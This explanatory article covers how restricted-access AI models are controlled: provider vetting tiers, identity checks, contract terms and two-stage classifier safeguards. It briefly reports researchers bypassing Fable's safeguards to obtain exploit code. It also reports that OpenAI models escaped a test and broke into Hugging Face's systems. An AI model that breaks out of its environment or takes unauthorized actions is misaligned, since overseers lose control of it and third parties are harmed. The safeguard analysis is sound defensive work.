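# Controls on the outputs of restricted-access AI models

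## What restricted access is and why outputs are controlled

A restricted-access AI model is kept on its provider's own computers, and people can use it only under certain conditions. Some users must prove who they are, while others get the model with extra safeguards. Restricted access falls between publishing a model for anyone to download and not releasing it. Providers use it for models they consider too useful to withhold but too dangerous to give to everyone. In 2026, they built elaborate versions of it for cybersecurity and biology.

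A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A user sends a prompt, such as a question, a file of code or a long list of instructions, and the model computes an output. The output may be an answer, a program or, when the model works as an agent, a series of actions such as running commands. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else depends on a holder of the weights to run it for them and return the outputs. An output control is any measure that checks or limits the outputs users receive or what they do with them afterwards.

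On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model as two products at the same price. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the release, describes them as two configurations of the same weights. They differ in the software around the model. Fable runs behind classifiers, which are separate automated systems that label requests and outputs as allowed or not. The classifiers check for content involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Claude's outputs, and work on building frontier AI systems. When a classifier triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who use Fable through its programming interface get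 a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted into the same fallback.

Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the first users of Mythos 5, who were partners in Project Glasswing. That project had given selected defenders an earlier Mythos model in April. The company planned a third combination for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

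By Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions the public had in effect the same model as the vetted partners. Most customers therefore lost very little. On hacking tests, which do trigger the classifiers, Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8. People who ordinarily work in the blocked fields lost more. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including harmless ones, so an average over all sessions doesn't show how much a virologist lost.

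### Why the provider keeps the weights

These controls would not work if Anthropic had published the model's weights. People who download a model can run it on their own machines without the classifiers that the provider runs alongside it, and they can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The provider cannot see their prompts or the model's outputs. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) also point out in *Position Paper* that nobody can retract a downloadable model once it has spread, and that decision-makers know less about who is using it and for what.

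Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, gave the fullest early account of the alternative in *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane observed that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does things. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

Sharing only part of the information does not achieve the same thing as restricted access. Selective disclosure works for facts such as those in medical records, because one can reveal some and withhold others. But knowledge of how to do something has many uses, and Shevlane argued that no amount of it is enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text.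 Users could generate nothing unless they found a substitute for that code online, in which case they had full use of the model.

Limits on use work only while users cannot alter the model or build their own copy, so structured access also needs controls on modification and reproduction. The most basic of these is keeping the weights on a guarded server. Every control on outputs depends on this, and it can fail. Anthropic wrote at the June launch that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The company did not think that such states were making this a priority.

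### Dual use

The dangerous skills in question are dual-use, meaning that they serve both protective and harmful ends. A provider could block them for everyone, but that would also prevent their protective use.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders search for vulnerabilities to repair them, and write exploits to confirm that a suspected flaw is real and judge its urgency. Attackers want the same vulnerabilities and exploits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the April partners received, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it, but until they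 did, the finding would have been as useful to a saboteur as to them.

The biological example concerns adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use as a delivery vehicle. Designers who change the virus's genes need to know whether its outer shell will still assemble. Anthropic tested its models on unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The Mythos-class models predicted the results better than sophisticated protein models, although nobody had explicitly trained them to do this. This ability is good for gene therapy, but Anthropic also saw it as a warning because it could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test covered only one step in designing a virus, and shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting.

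In both fields, two people with opposite aims may send the same prompt. A penetration tester, whom a system's owner hires to break in, differs from an attacker in having permission, which can't be determined from the code. A provider that looks only at text must either block borderline requests and fail the defenders, or allow them and help some attackers. This is the main reason providers that inspect content have also begun to vet people.

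### Three points of control

A provider can vet users before giving them access, inspect prompts and outputs as they pass through its system, and use contract terms to restrict what users do with outputs afterward. Shevlane covered procedures such as vetting, as well as limits built into software, but left aside licenses and other legal tools. The 2026 programs also rely on contract terms.

A tester at a security firm might want a model to write an exploit to prove that a suspected vulnerability in a client's payment server is real. The rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company rewrote in October 2026, show how such a request is handled.

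Well before our tester sends a prompt, the firm must verify its identity as a business and provide evidence that it does this work, such as a recognized testing accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. It must also attest to its own security, including background checks and control over the devices its staff use. These security measures guard against intruders taking over an honest firm's account, which is a separate danger from dishonest applicants. An approved firm receives one of several tiers of access, and its administrator then decides which employees get it, including our tester.

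The prompt now goes to a Mythos model with loosened safeguards. The rules still prohibit every approved user from some acts, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and extortion, and from making any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic also warns approved users that the classifiers may still block work that the rules allow. If the request passes, the model returns the exploit. By default, the provider stores the exchange for 30 days so that it can look for misuse that no single message would reveal.

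A member of the public who sends the same prompt to Fable gets a different result. The version of Fable released in November 2026 still blocks requests for exploit generation and penetration testing, and Opus 4.8 still answers them instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Once the tester's exploit is on the firm's computer, the contract governs what the firm may do with it. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. The payment server belongs to a client, so the firm needs separate approval to do this work for the client. Under that approval, the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may not prompt the model or see its raw output. A firm that serves clients without this approval breaks the terms, and Anthropic can remove it from the program.

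Of the three points, later use is the one the provider sees least. The tester can run the exploit against another company's server, and the provider may never learn of it. Removal from the program is a serious penalty for a firm that depends on such work, but a small one for someone who needed only one exploit. One response is to limit what the system outputs. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific product, such as a patch or a security alert. From August it let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's own code and returns findings with suggested repairs. Users of the tool have no way to ask for an exploit. Some risk remains because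 a description of an unrepaired flaw also shows an attacker where to look, but far fewer people could use that description than could use a finished exploit.

### From GPT-2 to the present

Staged release means opening a model to successively larger groups over time. At each new stage, the provider loosens one or more of the three points of control by relaxing the entry requirements, letting more content through or permitting more kinds of later use, ideally after seeing what happened at the previous stage.

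The best-known early case was a staged release. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications", and OpenAI published a much smaller one instead. Over nine months it released four sizes, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied the risks. OpenAI published the weights of the largest too, and called the release a test case for developers of later, more powerful models. With GPT-3 in 2020 it kept the weights and offered an interface to approved users. Shevlane's summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, describes this as the leading example of structured access, in which OpenAI could ban uses such as targeted political advertising, watch for violations and cut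 off violators. Shevlane connected structured access to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are plain they can no longer be undone. A provider that can withdraw a model can avoid this dilemma, but only if the weights stay secret. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

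The main change since then is in what each stage consists of. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and its control ended with the last one. Anthropic keeps the Mythos and Fable weights at every stage, and changes who may use the models and which requests are allowed. Control has also become finer. The GPT-3 rules depended largely on what kind of application a developer was building, and a main worry was mass-produced disinformation. Providers now sort individual requests and give different people different answers from the same model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was already vetting security researchers under a two-tier system similar to Anthropic's.

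That headline points to the old objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that run it. Shevlane answered that developers could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate them. Kembery and colleagues likewise list stifled research and centralized power among the harms of too much caution. Practice has moved only slightly toward outside control. The US government takes part in reviewing applicants for the most dangerous security work, but Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion.

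Settings can be tightened or loosened quickly, as happened with Fable and Mythos. Three days after their launch, the US government placed export controls on both models because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had obtained a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users, which it could not have done if it had published their weights. Anthropic maintained that the technique had yielded only routine defensive work and that every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but this also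 led to more false blocks (harmless requests that the safeguard stops) in everyday coding. Fable returned on July 1.

Anthropic then loosened the settings. In September it let Fable 5.1 carry out some vulnerability discovery, and in October it opened the verification program's new tiers to applicants. It released the latest pair on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two, like the first pair, as a single underlying model. Help Net Security reported that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked requests about 55% less often than its predecessor, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but this can't be judged from the number of blocks, which falls both when a classifier gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones and when it lets more of both through.

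## Vetting users and sorting them into tiers

Vetting lets a provider loosen its classifiers for people whose identity and work it has checked, and keep them strict for everyone else.

OpenAI began vetting security workers in February 2026 through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals went through an automated identity check, and some organizations could enter a partnership. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company then expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered its highest tiers a model trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI now runs the program as Daybreak. Since August it has had two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for work that includes attacking systems with permission.

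Anthropic selected the members of Project Glasswing itself. Alongside it, Anthropic ran a first Cyber Verification Program, which took applications but offered a single level of access, and only to less capable models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version that absorbed Glasswing and had three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. A red team attacks an organization's systems, with its permission, to test the defenses.

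Tiers let a provider apply a light check to a hospital's security analyst who only wants to take apart malicious software, and a much stricter one to a red team that wants help writing exploits. A single level of access would need one check for both. If that check were strict enough for the red team, it would keep out the analyst, but making it easy enough for the analyst would give too many people help writing exploits.

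### From application to withdrawal

An organization applies once and describes what its security team does and how it will use the model. Anthropic accepts the application only from an owner or administrator of the organization's account. OpenAI lets other employees start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit it.

The provider then checks the applicant's identity. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may ask for a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and business registration number. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI checks individuals using a government ID, know-your-customer checks like those banks run on new clients, and other signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Both companies use the contractor Persona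 for identity checks. Anthropic's users can try again if a check fails because of a blurry photo or an expired document, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*.

Applicants must next show that their work is legitimate. For Defense Access, a description of the work is enough. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants proof that it can confirm independently of the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry or a page run by a certificate's issuer. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A company's in-house red team must document the company's security program, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that its members can do the work, through certifications, published research or a redacted test report. The US government helps review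 applicants for Specialized Access. These applicants must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and must list the tasks they can't do with Red Team Access.

An approved account is worth stealing, so both companies also set rules for account security. The most familiar form of multi-factor authentication, a password plus a code sent by text message, is vulnerable to phishing, in which a fake login page captures both. Phishing-resistant methods use a cryptographic credential, often called a passkey, that works only on the genuine site. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant methods for its upper two tiers and will require them for Defense Access from December 15, 2026.

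OpenAI goes further with individuals, who must keep a passkey on a physical security key. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy or sync to another device. During registration, the key must also send OpenAI signed information about its hardware model for verification. OpenAI first told existing members to comply by September 1, then moved the deadline to October 1.

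For most organizations, approval alone doesn't loosen the model's safeguards. On Anthropic's business platforms, an administrator must assign the tier to a staff role or to a workspace other than the default one. Anthropic advises giving each tier its own workspace. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default. An administrator enables Daybreak for certain people or projects, and an approved user of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, must still turn on a toggle before making a request. These steps matter because a company may use the same account for security work and a public chatbot. If approval loosened the safeguards across the whole account, anyone using the chatbot could reach the less restricted model.

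OpenAI's individual members can lose approval for misuse, but also for letting an eligible subscription lapse, switching off the required account security or removing their last qualifying hardware key. Fixing the problem doesn't restore access. A member who lost access over account security must repeat the identity check and go through review again, with no promise of readmission.

### The tiers compared

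Defense Access and Daybreak Blue cover similar work, including malware analysis, responding to break-ins and confirming that suspected vulnerabilities are real. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing and exploit development, and Specialized Access extends these to critical infrastructure. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. The table gives the rules as of the start of December 2026.

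| Tier | Who may apply, and with what evidence | Models with loosened safeguards | How it is switched on | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations. Identity or business check, description of work, multi-factor authentication | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Automatic on individual and Team plans; otherwise by an administrator | No default limit | Two days |
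| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations only. Accreditation or other proof of offensive work, background checks, organization-controlled devices | Same models, fewer blocks | By an administrator | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations only. Authority to test critical systems, a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet, further device security | Same models, fewest blocks | By an administrator | 25 | None set |
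| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals: age 18 or over, identity check, paid plan, hardware key. Organizations: details of their capabilities and intended work | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra only inside an organization approved for Red | Off by default; enabled by an administrator for organizations, then for each request | None stated | None stated |
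| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations only, apart from a few exceptions. Separate approval from Blue | All of these, plus GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval | Off by default, as for Blue | None stated | None stated |

Anthropic gives all three tiers the same models and varies how much the safeguards block, while OpenAI also varies the models. Blue members can use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest general model, but only with the same safeguards as the public. They get reduced refusals on older or smaller models. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, is in effect a third tier, above Red. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model went first to a limited number of Red customers, with additional identity and account-security requirements. For example, requests sent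 by customers' own programs must come from approved network addresses.

Both companies have measured the gap between their tiers. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test of whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each setting. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt with the public's safeguards. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, so the other 16 failed because of the model's own limits.

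OpenAI tested its models on sensitive requests about subjects such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with public safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95%. Part of that gap comes from training. Blue removed a layer of screening around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still declined many of the requests.

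These tests consist mostly of offensive work, which the lower tiers aren't meant to allow. They show that the boundary between the tiers is sharp, but they don't measure how much Defense Access or Blue helps an analyst with malware, which is what most applicants to those tiers would want to know.

### A small firm applies

Suppose that a penetration-testing firm has five testers and wants Red Team Access. A larger firm could qualify with a single proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation, full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a recent credit in the public CVE catalog of known software flaws. Our firm has none of these, so it must use the route that Anthropic provides for smaller firms, which requires four things together:

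- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm must also attest that it has phishing-resistant logins, accounts on its own web domain, devices under its control, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. It must replace its API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to the model, at least every seven days. A bank already has most of this in place, but five people working on their own laptops may have to buy equipment and change how they work before they can apply. They also need an account other than Anthropic's Team plan for small groups, which gives only Defense Access.

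Suppose the firm sends everything in. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. If the firm meets the conditions for Defense Access, it gets that tier in the meantime. Its testers can then use Mythos 5.2 to analyze malware or check whether a reported vulnerability in the firm's own software is real. They still can't use it for penetration testing, which is the firm's main business, and work for clients needs further approval in any case.

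Once the firm has Red Team Access, its administrator sets up a separate workspace, turns off API keys there and adds the testers named in the application. The administrator also counts toward the limit of 75 places. Five people are well within that limit, but a large firm that exceeds it loses access in every workspace until it removes someone. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm keeps any lower tier it has received and can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

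The firm would find it harder to prepare for Daybreak Red. OpenAI says it may ask about an applicant's capabilities, intended work and trustworthiness, but its public guidance has no comparable list of the evidence it accepts.

### What vetting can establish

A successful check gives the provider a real name or a registered business to connect to any later misuse. The provider can then close the account and, if necessary, give the name to the police. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists legal attestations among Daybreak's controls, so a user who breaks the rules also breaks a signed promise. These measures should deter people who depend on anonymity.

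Vetting also establishes a plausible purpose. A firm that has tested networks for years has an obvious use for exploits, and an attacker would need time and money to build the same record. But offensive certifications test whether someone can break into systems, a skill as useful to a criminal as to a consultant. Application documents also cover only the past, so they cannot rule out that an honest tester will later fall into debt or take a job with a dishonest employer.

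It is also hard to know who is using an account. Biometric Update distinguishes the identity check, which connects a person to an account once, before approval, from the hardware passkey, which protects the account at each login. The passkey shows that whoever is logging in has the physical key and can use it. This excludes a remote thief who has only the password, but a member can still give the key to a friend, and malicious software on the member's computer can act after the login.

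The provider knows even less about individual users when they get access through an organization. It verifies the business and lets an administrator choose the users. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access goes to everyone in the organization. Anthropic's requirements for background checks and controlled devices are meant to compensate for this, but it relies largely on the organization's word that it meets those requirements. Anthropic's software can enforce other rules directly. For example, it keeps a workspace inactive until the API-key settings are correct.

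When Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing in June, Justin Beals, head of the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that those cleared to use such models "become high-value targets". He wanted members checked continuously for compliance with the security rules. The programs have since moved partway toward this. OpenAI can remove an individual whose hardware key is no longer registered, but neither company can tell from a login whether a firm has stopped running background checks on new employees.

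OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologized and invited the account owners to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

### Delays and borrowed judgment

Careful vetting takes staff time. In July, when the Cyber Verification Program had one level, Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. When it opened the three tiers in October, it first set a target of seven business days for all of them. Its targets are now two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and it admits that it is missing the second. Customers who reach Mythos through another company's cloud wait about another five business days after approval.

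Two days is a long wait in an emergency. During the summer, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident, and that Blue fixes this problem. However, Blue helps only organizations that obtained approval and switched it on before they needed it.

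Providers save time by relying on certificates and registries. If an examining body has already judged a tester competent, an Anthropic reviewer doesn't have to, and can confirm the certificate on that body's website in minutes. But these records miss some qualified applicants. A skilled tester who learned on the job may have no certificate. A researcher whose public credits for finding vulnerabilities are in their own name can't use them to qualify a new firm, because the proof must be in the firm's name.

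Some qualified people will therefore be rejected. In its July guidance, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, and offered an appeal form. Neither that page nor its successors gives an error rate. OpenAI's support staff can't reverse a verification decision or explain which check produced it. Keeping the checks secret makes it harder for impostors to prepare, but it also means honest applicants don't know what to fix.

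### Who gets the best tools

Decisions about who gets access affect competition as well as safety. Axios observed in June that security companies, which for decades competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Organizations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access benefits the AI companies, since they can sell their most powerful models while keeping them from attackers.

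Anthropic moved the organizations it had chosen for Glasswing into Specialized Access, its least restricted tier, without reviewing them again for the models they already used. New applicants must go through the in-depth review. Independent researchers can't apply for the upper tiers of either program, even though many of them find vulnerabilities for a living.

Foreign applicants face obstacles that better paperwork can't remove. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Anthropic said in its October guidance that it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that the capabilities could be diverted or the organization compelled to hand over access. It also said it takes more care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, since a government that can force a local company to share its account can get around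 any identity check. But they depend on a company's location and customers, so an honest firm in some countries may have no way to qualify.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the selection is fair. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reports that the June expansion of Glasswing reached more than 15 countries, which Anthropic would not name. The Financial Times identified 14: India and 13 wealthy countries in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region.

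The providers reply that vetting widens access. Without it, they would have to block dangerous security work for everyone or hand-pick a few partners, as Anthropic did in April. OpenAI says its principle is to use objective criteria and strong identity checks so that legitimate defenders of all sizes can get access. An automated check doesn't depend on whether the applicant knows anyone at the company, and it costs little to run a thousand times. OpenAI also says that no purchase or contract guarantees access to Daybreak. Anthropic says it aims to bring Mythos-level defense to as many defenders as it safely can.

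This reply is convincing for the lower tiers. An individual with a passport, a paid plan and a security job can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic expects many companies doing defensive work to qualify. By November, OpenAI counted thousands of security professionals in Daybreak. Neither company has published how many applicants it rejects, or from which countries, so outsiders can't tell how evenly the checks work.

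The reply is weaker for the upper tiers, where people make the decisions and the criteria leave room for judgment. OpenAI's Daybreak approvals depend, among other factors, on an applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, which a famous vendor can demonstrate more easily than a five-person firm. Anthropic makes a real concession to small testing firms by accepting ordinary business records instead of accreditation, but they must still already have clients and certified staff.

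Being left out hurts defenders more when attackers can get capable models elsewhere. Some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Those attackers need no approval, though their models are some months behind the best restricted ones. Products such as Claude Security let a company benefit from a restricted model without direct access, but they do little for an unapproved penetration tester, whose clients pay for proof that someone could break in.

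## Automatic inspection of requests and outputs

Most users of a restricted-access model are never vetted, and vetted users can still misuse it. Providers therefore also inspect requests and outputs. Staff could not read every conversation, or read quickly enough to stop an answer before the user sees it, so providers use classifiers that run alongside the model.

Providers train models to decline dangerous requests, but a jailbreak (a prompt or method designed to get past a safeguard) can lead a model to answer anyway. A classifier adds a second, separately trained defense, so an attacker has to get past both. Anthropic also searches past conversations for patterns of misuse, which may expose attackers whom neither defense stopped.

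### The two stages of Fable's cyber safeguards

Fable 5 launched with two-stage cyber safeguards. A small classifier called a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which Anthropic trained as a classifier. The two classifiers' results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. To build one, researchers run many conversations through the model, label each as harmful or harmless, and find the pattern of activations that best separates the two groups. A linear probe, the simplest type, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

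*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b*

Here the *a*s are the activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the conversation. The main model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

Activations can also carry information that is hard to see in the text. If a user hides a request in code words, the model still has to decode the request to answer it, and a probe may detect the decoded meaning. But activations differ between models, so each model needs its own probe. When Anthropic ran a public contest to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, it could reuse Fable's language-model classifier but had to train a new probe on the same data.

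The language-model classifier costs much more to run, but it is better at using context. For example, it can distinguish a student's question about a famous computer worm from a request to write one. Running it only on traffic that the probe flags saves most of the cost. The provider can also use a low threshold for flagging, because a harmless conversation that the probe flags only gets a second check.

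Anthropic started the training data for the cyber classifiers with conversations that broke its rules, altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then had automated attackers try to beat the classifiers, and added their attacks to the data over several rounds. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers them the route to widespread abuse. A criminal gains far more from an agent that can break into one network after another than from an explanation of how ransomware works.

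### What the classifiers should block

In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what it wanted Fable 5's cyber classifiers to stop. It divides security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, evading antivirus software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
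| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, though some false blocks occur |

Some of the prohibited techniques also have defensive uses. Security teams, for instance, practice evading antivirus software to find out whether an attacker could do it. Anthropic blocks requests for these techniques because it judges that they help attackers far more than defenders.

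The boundary between the two dual-use categories depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that many available models can find, so that someone repairs them, but would rather it not find flaws that only Fable can find. The boundary therefore moves as competitors' models improve. It is also hard for a classifier to apply, because a request to check a file for bugs reads the same whether the file contains an obvious mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would notice. The difference may become clear only after the model has found the flaw.

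Fraud without malware, cheating in games and scraping websites are outside the scope of these classifiers, although other classifiers block some of them.

### Earlier versions and OpenAI's equivalent

Anthropic modeled Fable's safeguards on its constitutional classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" was a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model used it to generate many example conversations, and the researchers trained classifiers on these. One classifier checked prompts and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. In a test on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, and the model refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

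A classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question, as when an answer lists ingredients under innocent names. The next generation of classifiers checked the prompt and answer together, which was more robust but took more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced a two-stage arrangement to reduce this load. A classifier that needed little computing screened every exchange and sent suspicious ones to a better classifier. With some other improvements, this cut the added computing by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness. Combining a linear probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. The final system needed about a fortieth of the computing of the single classifier that checked everything, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

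Fable's cyber safeguards face a harder problem than the earlier classifiers, which Anthropic built mainly to stop help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Few people ask about those weapons, but millions of programmers fix security bugs, so dangerous requests in cybersecurity look much more like everyday ones.

OpenAI also checks traffic in stages. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, summarized the arrangement that OpenAI described for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier looks for cybersecurity or biology content in every conversation and passes what it flags to a slower model trained to reason about safety. Separate classifiers monitor GPT-5.6's activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while another check decides whether to block it.

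OpenAI's newest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), is quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It describes safeguards that are meant to stop malicious users and now also to stop the model itself from taking unauthorized actions during legitimate work. The second purpose had become urgent after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring that can halt such activity.

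OpenAI continues to monitor GPT-6.2 users whom it has approved for looser safeguards, and it still restricts the most dangerous kinds of help. After tests showed that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, OpenAI also adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Classifiers are particularly useful when a new model is easier to jailbreak, because they don't rely on the model to refuse.

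### What happens after a block

When Fable falls back to an Opus model in one of Claude's apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic warns that Fable may then fall back again because the original request is still in the conversation, and suggests editing the request before trying again. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

Content the user never typed may cause a fallback to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory. For example, a programmer who asks for a summary of an article about a security flaw could trigger a fallback because the article contains exploit code.

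By default, developers get a refusal instead of a fallback, but they can set up a fallback in two ways. Their own software can send the request to another model, or Anthropic's servers can do so automatically and record the switch in the response. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), published on launch day, gives instructions for both methods. Some developers may prefer to keep the refusals because they have tested their products only with Fable and don't want answers from a different model.

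Fallback inconveniences harmless users less than a refusal does, because they still get an answer from a capable model. But it is only as safe as the weaker model that answers. Anthropic concluded that Fable gave the public no additional help with hacking because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which was already public. By August, Anthropic was sending Fable's blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Each upgrade of this kind gives better answers to harmless users who were blocked by mistake, but it also gives more help to anyone whose request deserved blocking.

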